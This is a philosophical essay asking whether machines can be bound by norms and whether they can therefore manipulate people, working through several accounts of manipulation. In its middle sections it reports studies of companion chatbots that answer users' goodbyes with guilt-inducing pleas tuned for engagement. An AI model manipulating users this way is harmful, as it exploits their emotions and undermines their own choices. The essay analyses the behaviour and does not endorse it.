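# Whether machines can be bound by norms, and what this means for accounts of manipulation

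## Why would it matter to manipulation whether machines are bound by norms?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people do, believe or feel that philosophers usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers someone reasons and lets them weigh those reasons, while coercion threatens consequences so bad that a reasonable person could hardly be expected to refuse. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two, and calling something manipulative is usually a criticism. People say it of friends, salesmen and politicians, and lately of machines such as recommendation algorithms, targeted advertising and chatbots. Some philosophers hold that manipulating someone consists partly in breaking a norm, such as a duty to treat the other person as someone who can think for herself. If they are right, a machine can manipulate people only if norms bind machines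 at all, which is far from obvious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces the subject through two characters, Irving and Tonya. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and he has run out of arguments. He could still try a guilt trip. Suppose they are at a party and Tonya wants to go home. Irving falsely says that her leaving will ruin his evening, and she stays out of guilt. Another everyday case is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The teenager isn't tricking the parent, who knows exactly what the teenager wants and gives in out of weariness.

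Ordinary speakers call both of these manipulation, although they work quite differently, and rival accounts define manipulation as essentially bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Not everything between persuasion and coercion is manipulation, however. A candidate who dresses up for an interview hopes that her clothes will impress the panel, although they are almost no evidence of what she is like on a normal day, and few people would say that she manipulates the panel. So "neither persuasion nor coercion" narrows down what manipulation is without fully defining it. One tempting way to complete the definition is to bring in norms, by adding that Irving does something to Tonya that he ought not to do, while the candidate wrongs nobody.

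### Four ways of standing to a norm

A norm is a standard for what someone ought or ought not to do, believe or feel. Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of *Norm and Action*, separated norms such as the laws of a state from laws of nature by asking which has to be corrected when behaviour and law disagree. Astronomers correct their prediction if a planet strays from its predicted path, whereas the police try to correct a motorist who breaks the traffic code.

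A thing can stand to a norm in several ways, and arguments about machines often slide from one to another.

The least demanding way to relate to a norm is to conform to it, which means behaving as the norm requires, for whatever reason or for none. A newborn asleep at midnight and the cot it sleeps in both conform to a by-law against noise after eleven.

A thing can be measured against a norm without being bound by it. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock, and its owner may repair it or throw it out, but it has committed no offence, because nobody required anything of it. Von Wright used the term "ideal rules" for norms about what things ought to *be*, as opposed to what agents ought to do, and he noted that we talk in a similar way about watches, cars and hammers. He left open whether such talk states norms or only facts about which properties a tool needs to serve its purpose.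 People can be measured this way too. If a midwife compares a newborn's weight with a chart and finds it low, she has reason to worry but no reason to blame the baby.

A norm *binds* something when it addresses that thing, so that the thing's failure to conform counts as a breach. A driver doing fifty in a thirty zone breaches the speed limit even if she missed the sign or thinks the limit is silly. A newborn who screams at night does not breach a noise by-law, because noise by-laws do not address babies. In von Wright's account of the norms he called prescriptions, which include commands, statutes and traffic rules, an authority wants certain conduct from certain subjects, makes the requirement known to them and attaches a penalty for disobedience. Moral norms fit this account badly, and von Wright asked who gave the moral law. This matters for manipulation because the norm that a manipulator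 is thought to break is usually a moral one, and nobody can look up who issued it or to whom.

Companies complicate matters because the law binds them although they are not people. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a later chapter of the same book, von Wright allowed any kind of agent capable of human action to be a norm-subject, including groups. His example is a captain who orders the passengers of an overloaded boat to see to it that one of them gets off. The order is to the passengers together, and the captain has not ordered any one of them to leave. Similarly, when a company fails to file its accounts, the duty it breaches is the company's. This suggests that a norm-subject need not have a brain of its own, which would support the view that norms could bind a machine. But von Wright declined to say whether the acts of such bodies reduce to the acts of their members. If they do, a company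 is bound only because it has people in it who can obey, and a machine has no such people.

Finally, one can follow a norm because it is a norm. Suppose two drivers pass the same speed limit sign at twenty-eight miles an hour. One is stuck behind a tractor and would otherwise go faster, while the other slowed down because of the sign. The limit binds both drivers and both conform to it, but only the second is following it. Something is norm-responsive if it can recognise what a norm requires and act on it for that reason. Being bound by a norm requires at most this ability, not its use, since the speed limit still binds a driver who never looks at signs. A newborn lacks the ability, and it is natural to suppose that this is why no norm binds it.

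Much of what people say about AI systems could describe either a faulty clock or a driver who breaks a traffic rule. When a chatbot insults a customer, its developers may report that it "violated" their guidelines. This could mean either that the chatbot breached a requirement that applied to it, as the driver did, or that the product was defective, like the clock.

### The farewell example

A woman is chatting with a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. When she types "goodnight", the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays a while longer. No person wrote that reply, but the company that runs the app trained the chatbot to prolong use.

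Companion apps commonly send manipulative replies when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, two hundred times per app. They coded 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps as emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. The coders classified each reply by what it said to the departing user, so they didn't need to decide whether an app can have duties.

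The same team then ran an experiment in which 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and said goodbye. People who got a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average. Those who got "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed 42 seconds and sent about four times as many messages. Those who got a reply hinting that there was more to tell stayed 98 seconds. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time or messages in any condition. More surprisingly, guilt did not explain them either, though it may take longer than fifteen minutes to develop. A little over half of the people who replied to the pleading message did so politely.

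De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the apps came to produce such replies. Developers might have prompted for them, or they might have emerged from training. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers at Chai built for engagement in a system where nobody writes the replies. They started with a language model fine-tuned on novels, because they had found that ordinary conversational data led to dull replies. They then trained a second model, the reward model, on logged conversations to estimate how likely a reply was to keep the user engaged. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. In the app, the chatbot drafts several candidate replies (four, in the first tests), the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. In trials on groups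 of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

No one writes a line about loneliness, or decides that loneliness should come up, at any step. If pleading keeps people typing, it scores well. Irvine and colleagues reasonably assumed that people talk for longer when they find a chatbot captivating, but a conversation that continues because the user feels awkward about leaving gets the same label. Training for engagement does not guarantee pleading, since Chai had the lowest rate of the five offending apps in the later audit. The farewell example assumes a case where the training did produce pleading.

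If Irving had sent the same message to Tonya, it would have been a guilt trip, and nobody would hesitate to say he was manipulating her.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The trouble comes from four claims, each of which has something going for it.

1. Manipulating someone involves breaking a norm that binds the manipulator.
2. Only something that a norm binds can break that norm.
3. Norms do not bind machines.
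4. Some machines manipulate people.

If the companion chatbot manipulated the woman who said goodnight, it broke a norm that binds it (claim 1). But no norm binds it (claim 3), so it did not manipulate her. This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to this chatbot, so it follows that no machine manipulates anyone and that claim 4 is false.

Claims 1 and 3 are enough for the contradiction. Claim 2 is needed to support the wording of claim 1. In defining manipulation, a philosopher may say only that the manipulator violates some norm, and claim 2 lets us infer that the norm binds the manipulator. Anyone who rejects claim 2 must therefore also remove the last four words from claim 1.

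In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson observed that many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator either to have certain mental states or to violate norms, and that it is unclear whether machines can be subject to any norms. Mental states, especially intentions, have received most of the attention. The two worries are distinct, though easily confused. Whether a machine has intentions depends on what goes on inside it and explains its behaviour, whereas whether a norm binds it depends on what anyone can require of it. These questions can have different answers, since a cat that intends to catch a bird breaches no duty in doing so, while a driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing breaches a duty unintentionally.

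Both worries arise for the account of manipulation that Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a summary of the paper for general readers, attributes to most philosophers in the field. On this account, a manipulator intends to get the target to do something and shows insufficient concern for the target as an agent. A machine without intentions fails the first condition. It may also be unable to meet the second. A chatbot may have no concern for its user, as a toaster has none, but this counts as insufficient concern only if some concern was due. If no norm binds the chatbot, it is hard to see how any could be due. So giving machines intentions would not by itself make them manipulators on this account.

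We have to give up at least one of the claims in the list. The most cautious choice is to give up claim 4 and say that people speak loosely when they call machines manipulative. The reply to "goodnight" may still do harm, and the people who built the app may still be manipulators, using the chatbot as a forger uses a printing press. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some softer versions of this view, in which machines manipulate in a weaker sense or exert influence that merely resembles manipulation. Against this, Pepp and colleagues imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend videos that will interest people, measuring interest by viewing time. After training, the algorithm shows users of all political views extreme-right videos urging insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some watch in sympathy and others in horror. The horrified viewers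 seem to have been manipulated, although the engineer did not foresee this and was not trying to manipulate anybody. One could answer that the engineer was careless and that carelessness also breaks a norm, but that would not settle whether a careless person manipulates anyone.

Anyone who rejects claim 3 is saying that the machine is bound by norms, as the driver is and the clock is not. They need an argument about what makes norms bind the machine. Perhaps it is bound because it has a job to do, because it can recognise a requirement and act on it, or because others can hold it to account.

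Claim 2 is harder to give up. Anyone who drops it has to explain how something can breach a norm that was never addressed to it. The obvious model is a slow clock, which "breaks" the standard for clocks in the sense that it fails to meet it. If this kind of breach were enough for manipulation, the word "manipulation" would no longer carry any reproach, since we don't resent clocks for running slow.

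The remaining option is to drop claim 1. Manipulation could then be defined by what happens to the target or, as Pepp and colleagues propose, partly by why the influencing behaviour is there, and it would no longer matter whether norms bind machines. Children provide a separate reason to consider this option. Small children sulk and wheedle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it counterintuitive for a theory to imply that children cannot act manipulatively. If some of them do so before any norm binds them, the problem goes beyond claims 1 and 3, and claim 1 is wrong about people too. A defender of claim 1 can reply that children old enough to wheedle are old enough to be told not to, so norms already bind them. The loss from dropping claim 1 depends on how many current accounts of manipulation contain it.

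## Which accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to break a norm?

We can test whether an account requires the manipulator to break a norm by imagining an influencer that has beliefs, plans and intentions like anyone else's but is not bound by any norm. If the influencer could manipulate someone according to the account, the account does not contain claim 1, and people who hold it can go on calling machines manipulative even if norms do not bind machines. If it could not, the account is a norm-violation account, meaning that influence is manipulation only if the manipulator breaks a norm that binds the manipulator. The imaginary influencer has these mental states because many accounts require intentions, and a machine might not count as a manipulator simply because it lacks them.

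Some well-known definitions of manipulation can apply to an influencer that isn't bound by norms. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In their work on informed consent in medicine, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count it as manipulation when a patient takes a drug without being convinced that he should, because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. Something without duties could hide what it was doing or make refusal awkward. Accounts that use words like "norm", "insufficient" or "negligent" are harder to classify, because these words leave open whose norm is meant.

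### Norms for the target

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from eight cases that have little in common on the surface. In one, a swindler posing as a police officer talks a woman into withdrawing her life savings. In another, Shakespeare's Iago feeds Othello misleading evidence that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. In a third, a grown man sulks until his friend gives in. In a fourth, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Several of these cases involve no deception, so manipulation can't simply be a kind of lying.

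Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. Beliefs should be true, and the ones we attend to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw our attention to what is important. Iago tries to give Othello a false belief and unwarranted jealousy. Skinner's students gave him an urge to move towards the door, although he saw no reason to go there. In Noggle's example of sulking, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He is trying to make her give his preference more weight than she should on her turn, not to inform her of it, since she already knows what he wants.

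When Noggle wrote of getting someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to "violate" norms, he meant a violation by the person manipulated, such as Othello. His definition therefore does not endorse claim 1, though its wording could easily suggest that it does. Iago also does wrong, but the definition concerns only what he is trying to do to Othello. In Anne Barnhill's later definition, the manipulated person is also the one who falls short.

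People disagree about how much anger or guilt a situation calls for, so Noggle had to say whose ideals count. He chose the influencer's view of what would be ideal for the target. This makes manipulation parallel to lying, since someone who says something she believes is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. It also means that people can tell when they are manipulating, and there would be little point in prohibiting manipulation if they couldn't. The drawback is that sincere people never manipulate. If Hansel honestly believes that his wishes count double, his sulking is selfish but not manipulative, and Noggle thought much of children's sulking is like this. Similarly, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear may be doing something worse than manipulation, but he isn't manipulating anyone.

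The unbound influencer can satisfy Noggle's definition. It must have an opinion about what Othello ought to believe and feel, and try to move him away from that. Having the opinion requires some grasp of norms, but a person can understand a norm without being bound by it, as a childless man may know that parents must register a birth. If the companion chatbot fails the definition, that is because it has no view about how guilty the woman who said goodnight ought to feel, or because it isn't trying to do anything. Noggle's account may therefore threaten claim 4, but because it requires these mental states, not because it requires the manipulator to be bound by norms.

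Later in the paper, when Noggle asked what makes manipulation wrong, he did discuss a norm that binds the manipulator. He doubted that we have an implicit contract with strangers not to manipulate them, because contracts have to be enforceable and we can seldom tell what a stranger intends. He thought that friends and loved ones do have such an agreement, and that genuine friendship depends on it. Under Noggle's definition, someone outside every such agreement would still be manipulating a person if he tried to lead them astray.

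The 1996 account has difficulty with nagging and peer pressure, which often work without giving the target a faulty belief or an inappropriate feeling. Noggle's newer Mistake Account (2025), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, and in pressure it is an akratic choice, one that goes against the target's own better judgement. The woman with the companion app could make either mistake. She might stay up because she believes the chatbot will be lonely, or she might stay up without believing this, even though she thinks she ought to be asleep. Pressure probably doesn't always work through akrasia, since a parent who buys a nagging teenager a new phone may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the money. But if there is a mistake, it is the target's, and the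 account doesn't require the manipulator to have duties.

### The politician who gives good reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that norms that apply to the target cannot explain every case of manipulation. His paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who finds out that voters care about the environment. She doesn't care about it at all, but she wins office by persuading them with good arguments for a true conclusion, that the environment should be protected. Klenk believes she manipulated the voters. If so, she did it without trying to make them fall short of any ideal.

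A defender of Noggle's account might argue that the voters did break a norm, most obviously one against letting insincere people sway them. Klenk replies that this comes close to a vicious circle, because manipulation would then be the attempt to make someone break a norm about not being manipulated. He concludes that the politician must be the one who broke a norm.

Two steps in this argument are open to question. First, not everyone will agree that the politician manipulates anybody. The voters got sound reasons, and if they ever found out, they might complain that she is a hypocrite. Second, even if she does manipulate them, the case shows only that something about her explains why. It could be how she chose her words, since she would have used bad arguments, or none, if those had worked better. It would take a further argument to show that choosing words this way breaks a norm.

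### Insufficient concern

Marcia Baron (2014) takes that further step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a manipulator aims to get another person to do what the manipulator wants and is reckless about how she does it. Her fault is that she cares too little about the other person as an agent, someone who makes their own decisions. Baron adds that the manipulator need not be aware of her aim.

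An attraction of this approach is that it covers people who don't set out to mislead anybody. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who are less attentive to her than she thinks they should be. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Noggle's 1996 definition may well not count her as a manipulator, because if she thinks her relatives ought to feel guilty, she isn't trying to move them away from what she takes to be ideal. Baron can say that Joan cares too little about whether her relatives make up their own minds.

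A rock, like the toaster, has no concern for anyone, but Pepp and colleagues point out in a footnote to *Manipulative Machines* that this doesn't make its concern insufficient. Concern is insufficient only when there is less of it than there should be, and saying that the rock has none doesn't imply that it should have some.

An amount can be insufficient without anyone having required more. A car with a litre of petrol may not have enough to reach the next town, but it has neglected no duty. Perhaps the chatbot's concern is insufficient in this sense, because more of it would have been needed for the woman to decide for herself when to stop talking. On this reading, we measure the chatbot's concern against a standard without supposing that the standard binds it, and the unbound influencer could show insufficient concern too.

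Baron's talk of recklessness makes this a strained reading of her view. In criminal law, reckless people knowingly take unjustified risks, and we blame them for it, as we would not blame a car for running out of petrol. The natural reading is that people owe one another a certain amount of concern as agents and that manipulators give less than they owe. On that reading, Baron's is a norm-violation account, and the unbound influencer cannot manipulate because it owes nobody anything.

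However, Baron also holds that some manipulation isn't wrong at all. She defends something like the view that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that other considerations can outweigh or cancel the presumption. The Encyclopedia's examples of cancelled presumptions include misdirection in sport. Suppose a footballer feints left and shoots right. If he owes the goalkeeper no concern for her decision about which way to dive, his concern for it cannot fall short of what he owes. So either the feint isn't manipulation, or "insufficient" refers to a standard that applies even when nothing is owed, which would bring back the petrol reading. Baron's easiest reply is that feints aren't manipulation.

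Eleven years earlier, Baron (2003) had described manipulativeness as a vice. In Aristotle's ethics, a virtue lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Baron placed the manipulative person at the excessive end of a scale for influencing others. At the other end is someone who won't speak up when a drunk guest is about to drive home. The Encyclopedia considers turning this into a definition, on which trickery and pressure would both be manipulation because they express the same vice. The definition would need a further condition, because people who coerce others also go too far in influencing them, as does someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop.

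A vice concerns what someone is like, so the standard behind it resembles von Wright's ideal rules for what things ought to be. A chatbot could fall short of such a standard by steering people too much. But excess alone isn't a vice. A clock that gains ten minutes a day runs too fast, and we don't blame it, whereas we blame manipulative people because they ought to restrain themselves. If manipulation must express a vice in this fuller sense, an influencer that isn't bound by norms can't manipulate.

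### Negligent or merely indifferent?

Klenk has called manipulation negligent, careless and indifferent influence, and the choice of word matters here. On his account, a persuader picks a method of influence because it will show the other person reasons, while a manipulator picks whatever works. A picture or a display of emotion can show reasons without an argument, provided it helps the person recognise the reasons she has and act on them. The politician manipulates the voters because she would have dropped her good arguments for anything more effective. In another of Klenk's examples, a school cafeteria manager manipulates pupils by arranging the food so that they eat more of the healthy dishes. He means well, and the pupils may be better off, but he didn't choose the arrangement to show them why healthy food is worth eating.

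The rock helps to separate two versions of this view. On the absent-care version, influence is manipulation if a concern for revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method. On the required-care version, the influencer must also have been under a requirement to have that concern. The unbound influencer can manipulate people on the absent-care version but not on the required-care version. (The rock manipulates nobody on either, because it isn't trying to influence anyone and has no function of doing so.)

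Much of Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* supports the required-care version, and he states claim 1 plainly. He argues that breaking a norm about one's intentions in influencing others is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. He writes that there is a norm of care in dealings between people and that manipulators violate it. The word "negligent" fits this view, since in law a negligent person fails to take care that she had a duty to take.

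The formal definition in the same paper, however, does not require the manipulator to break a norm. It consists of two conditionals: if a method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen another one; and if the influencer had chosen a certain method, it would have revealed reasons to the target. According to Klenk, someone who "violates" either conditional manipulates, but this only means that the conditional is false of him. "If the kettle had been empty, it would have switched itself off" is false of a kettle with no automatic shut-off, yet the kettle has broken no rule. The first conditional is likewise false of a chatbot that, like Chai's, picks its replies for engagement, because it would have chosen the line about loneliness even if that line had revealed no reason to stay.

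Klenk also weakens the required-care version by allowing that lovers and parents can manipulate in settings where nothing requires them to reveal reasons. Don Fallis, a philosopher who works on lying, has argued that deception needs a context in which people expect truthful assertion. Klenk doubts, because of cases like these, that manipulation needs anything similar. If a father manipulates his two-year-old by coaxing the child to bed with a silly voice, and nothing required him to give reasons for going to bed, then manipulation cannot consist in withholding required care. One could answer that a general norm of care applies everywhere and that the context decides only whether breaking it is morally wrong. But it is then hard to say what that norm demands of the father, who has done nothing amiss.

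Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* defines manipulation by an absence of care. On this account, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk explains this disregard as a lack of intention and says expressly that the concept is not moralised, though "disregards" sounds a little like an accusation. He contrasts his account with that of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that Sunstein relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence. This objection is very close to the point about the rock, since without such a theory nobody could say how much engagement would be enough.

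His writings on generative AI confirm this reading. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons. Both aims can be understood as functions instead of intentions. A "watch next" suggestion on a video site has the function of keeping people watching, not of revealing reasons to them. So the suggestion can be manipulative even if nobody intended anything, and whether or not the recommender system has duties. In a footnote, Klenk explains that he replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because manipulators often plan with great care. He wasn't trying to remove a norm, but the new word suits the absent-care version better, because calling someone careless criticizes them, whereas someone or something can be indifferent without breaking a norm.

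Klenk (2024) still uses a normative word, "ideal", in the blog post *Rethinking Manipulation*. He describes manipulation as a deviation from an ideal of persuasion, which is to influence people by showing them their reasons. But a thing can be compared with an ideal without being bound by it, as a clock is when we check it against a standard. So when Klenk discusses machines, he holds the absent-care version. The required-care version remains mainly in how he introduces the view in *Interpersonal Manipulation*.

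If the mere absence of an aim to reveal reasons makes influence manipulative, a great deal of influence is manipulative. A toy that plays a lullaby has the function of sending a toddler to sleep, and the tune reveals no reasons for sleeping, so on the functional reading the toy seems to manipulate the toddler. Klenk accepts similar results for parents and for many ordinary sales, and replies that manipulation need not be bad. He is more worried about generative AI, because if all its influence were manipulative, the concept would no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. In *(Online) Manipulation* he had suspected that machines face an obstacle in principle to influencing people without manipulating them, since most machines could not even grasp causes, let alone reasons. Chatbots can now explain at length why a tired person should go to bed. But on his view even a good explanation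 is indifferent if the system offers it only because explanations score well, just as the politician's good arguments were.

To tell the cases apart, Klenk suggests working out what a system's output would have been if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and comparing that with its actual output. A reply to "goodnight" with that aim might mention that the woman has an early start, or just wish her goodnight. The line about loneliness is unlike either, which is some evidence of indifference. Klenk wrote about systems tuned for influence as a possible future use of generative AI, although Chai's engineers had described such a system the year before.

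The required-care version would not count the toy as a manipulator, since a toy has no obligations to a toddler. But if norms do not bind machines, it excludes the companion chatbot for the same reason. Someone drawn to Klenk's view has to decide whether it is worse to count the toy as a manipulator or to exclude the chatbot.

### Norms that explain why manipulation is wrong

A philosopher can believe that *wrongful* manipulation breaks a norm without believing that all manipulation does. Patricia Greenspan (2003) holds a view of this kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. She describes manipulation as having elements of both coercion and deception, and holds that when it is immoral, this is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the manipulator and the target. These terms vary between relationships, so a poker player may feign despair over a good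 hand even though a financial adviser may not feign despair over a client's pension to sell her a new one.

If we turned this explanation into a definition, it would be a norm-violation account, because only a party to a relationship can break its terms. The company sells the companion app as a friend, and according to Noggle, friends have implicitly agreed not to manipulate each other. If no norm binds the chatbot, it cannot have agreed to anything. The woman may feel that a friend has let her down, but the only terms anyone could have broken are those between her and the company. On Greenspan's own view, the chatbot can manipulate her without wronging her if its reply mixes pressure with deception.

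On moralised definitions, manipulation always wrongs someone. A simple one defines manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion, much as murder is wrongful killing. Something that cannot do wrong cannot influence anyone wrongfully, so these definitions clearly include claim 1. Few philosophers accept them, and Allen Wood (2014) gave a good reason not to. Suppose a friend of Tonya's asks what was bad about Irving's guilt trip, and someone answers that it was manipulation. On a moralised definition, this means only that the guilt trip was a wrongful way of influencing Tonya, which is what the friend wanted explained. Wood prefers to use "manipulation" for objective facts about a situation that could give us reasons to condemn it.

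Justified manipulation is a further problem for moralised definitions. In one version of the Encyclopedia's story, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into saying where it is. Most people would say that he manipulates her and is right to do so. If "wrongful" means wrong all things considered, a moralised definition implies that he doesn't manipulate her. A defender can instead say that manipulation is always wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it. This accounts for Irving's case but doesn't answer Wood's objection.

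The objection is especially awkward for machines, because anyone trying to find out whether a chatbot does wrong by checking whether it manipulates people would already need to know whether it does wrong. But giving up moralised definitions does not get rid of claim 1. Baron's account identifies a particular failing, so Tonya's friend learns something from it, and it still requires manipulators to fall short of what they owe.

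Sophie Gibert's Reductive View (2023) ties wrongful manipulation to the infringement of rights, but it doesn't make breaking a norm a condition of manipulation itself. Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong *because* it is manipulation. When it is wrong, the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". The swindler who posed as a police officer, for example, wrongs his victim by taking her savings, as any thief would. Gibert thinks that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. She can therefore allow that a machine bound by no norms can manipulate people. If a wrong has occurred in such a case, someone who does have duties must have infringed a right.

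The Encyclopedia notes that Gibert has to find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and that we should have independent grounds for believing in that right. The farewell example is a hard case for her. The chatbot takes no money from the woman and makes no threats. A right against false statements might cover its claim that it will be lonely, if that claim is false, but would not cover a truthful reply that kept her talking by playing on her sympathy. A right not to have one's goodnights prolonged would cover both, but we seem to have no independent grounds for believing in it.

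Claim 1 is therefore less common than the debate's normative vocabulary suggests, though Baron's 2014 account, a serious one, includes it. The table applies each view to the farewell example, assuming that norms do not bind machines. It treats Baron's vice and Greenspan's terms of a relationship as definitions, which goes further than Greenspan herself does.

| Account | The norm | Whom it binds | Does the chatbot manipulate the woman? |
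|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle, 1996 | Ideals for belief, desire and emotion | The target | Only if it tries to move her away from what it takes to be ideal for her |
| Noggle's Mistake Account, 2025 | Standards that make a mental state or choice a mistake | The target | Yes, if the reply works through a mistake of hers, unless intention is also necessary |
| Baron, 2014 | Due concern for others as agents | The manipulator | No |
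| Baron's vice of manipulativeness, 2003 | Restraint in influencing others | The manipulator | No, though it may steer people too much |
| Klenk, required care | Care about revealing reasons | The manipulator | No |
| Klenk, absent care | None, though persuasion serves as an ideal for comparison | Nobody | Yes |
| Greenspan's terms of a relationship, 2003 | The terms between the two parties | Both parties | No |
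| Moralised definitions | Whatever norm makes the influence wrongful | The manipulator | No |
| Gibert, 2023 (about wrongness only) | The target's independent rights | Whoever has the matching duty | Left open, but the chatbot does not wrong her |

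## Does having a function put a machine under norms?

Hearts ought to pump blood and clocks ought to keep time, and we can say so without supposing that either understands anything. If this kind of "ought" is enough to bind a thing, then claim 3, that norms do not bind machines, is easy to reject, because chatbots have functions too and so there are things they ought to do.

### How a function sets a standard

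A thing's function is only part of what it does. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but a silent heart that pumped well would have nothing wrong with it. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) describe two ways something can acquire a function.

A thing can get a function from design or from a history of success. An artefact has a design function because its maker intended it to do something, so even a failed invention has one. A history of success gives a thing an etiological function (from the Greek for "cause"). For example, hearts exist today partly because they pumped blood in our ancestors, who benefited from it. Knives have both kinds of function, since makers intend them to cut and people keep making them because earlier knives cut well.

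A function sets a standard for how a thing should work. In normal conditions, the thing should work in the way that reliably gets the job done, and if it doesn't, it malfunctions. A donor heart on ice has stopped pumping but isn't malfunctioning, because those conditions aren't normal.

The norms set by a machine's design can conflict with those set by its history. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system designed to crash whenever it encounters a common tumour. The system works as its designer planned, but it fails its etiological function, because people keep making cancer detectors for their ability to recognise tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norm overrides the design norm in such cases. This seems right for cancer detectors, since no hospital would keep the system just because its designer meant it to crash.

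### From functions to obligations

Simion and Kelp wanted to explain how an AI system could be trustworthy without having goodwill or a good character. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be trustworthy is to be strongly disposed to fulfil one's obligations.
2. If a thing has a function, there are norms for how it should work, and it breaches them when it malfunctions.
3. AI systems have functions, which come from their design, their history or both.
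4. So AI systems have obligations that come from their functions.
5. An AI system is therefore trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil these obligations.

Nothing here requires the system to have a mind. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks it would be uncharitable to object that obligations require a psychology that machines lack. Many human obligations do require one, such as those we take on by making agreements, but it doesn't follow that all do. According to Carter, anyone who denies that AI systems have function-based obligations must deny either that these systems have functions or that functions generate norms.

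A third possibility is that functions generate norms that aren't obligations. A clock's function gives us a standard for judging the clock, but we need a further argument to show that the standard binds it.

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, argues that this further argument is missing. Suppose a bioengineer designs a human being to navigate vehicles, with a mind set on doing so, and this person survives because she is good at it. She still has no obligation to navigate. If being designed to navigate and surviving because of it don't oblige her, it is hard to see why they should oblige a satnav. Choi considers several ways to fill the gap. One is that a satnav might have a goal of navigating well, but this would show only that navigating is rational for it, not obligatory.

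Kelp and Simion (2024) answer their critics in a later paper, *Trustworthy AI*. They deny that a thing with a function has an unconditional obligation to fulfil it, so a satnav that nobody installs breaches no obligation. In their view, it ought to be the case that such things fulfil their function when they are working normally in normal conditions. But this doesn't deal with the navigator, who may be healthy, awake and sitting in the car with a map, and is still free to take up gardening instead. Kelp and Simion could reply that she has purposes of her own, which outweigh her maker's, whereas a satnav has none. However, having no purposes of one's own doesn't create an obligation to serve someone else's.

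### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

The phrase "what ought to be the case" recalls a distinction that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew in 1969. O'Shea (2018) discusses it in connection with language in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*. An ought-to-do, or "rule of action", is an instruction to do something. An ought-to-be, or "rule of criticism", is a standard for how things should be, and those things need not understand it. One of Sellars's examples is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. Another is that English speakers ought to respond to red apples by thinking that the apples are red. If a toddler calls a red apple green, the adults who teach her to speak have a reason to correct her, even though she isn't disobeying the rule.

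Ought-to-be's still have consequences for action. Sellars explained norms in terms of intentions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he held that intentions about what shall be the case must ultimately imply intentions to do something. If a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, somebody ought to oil the mechanism. If a cancer detector ought to recognise common tumours, its developers ought to fix it when it doesn't, and hospitals ought to stop using it in the meantime. On this view, functional norms bind the people who make, maintain and use the machine, rather than the machine itself.

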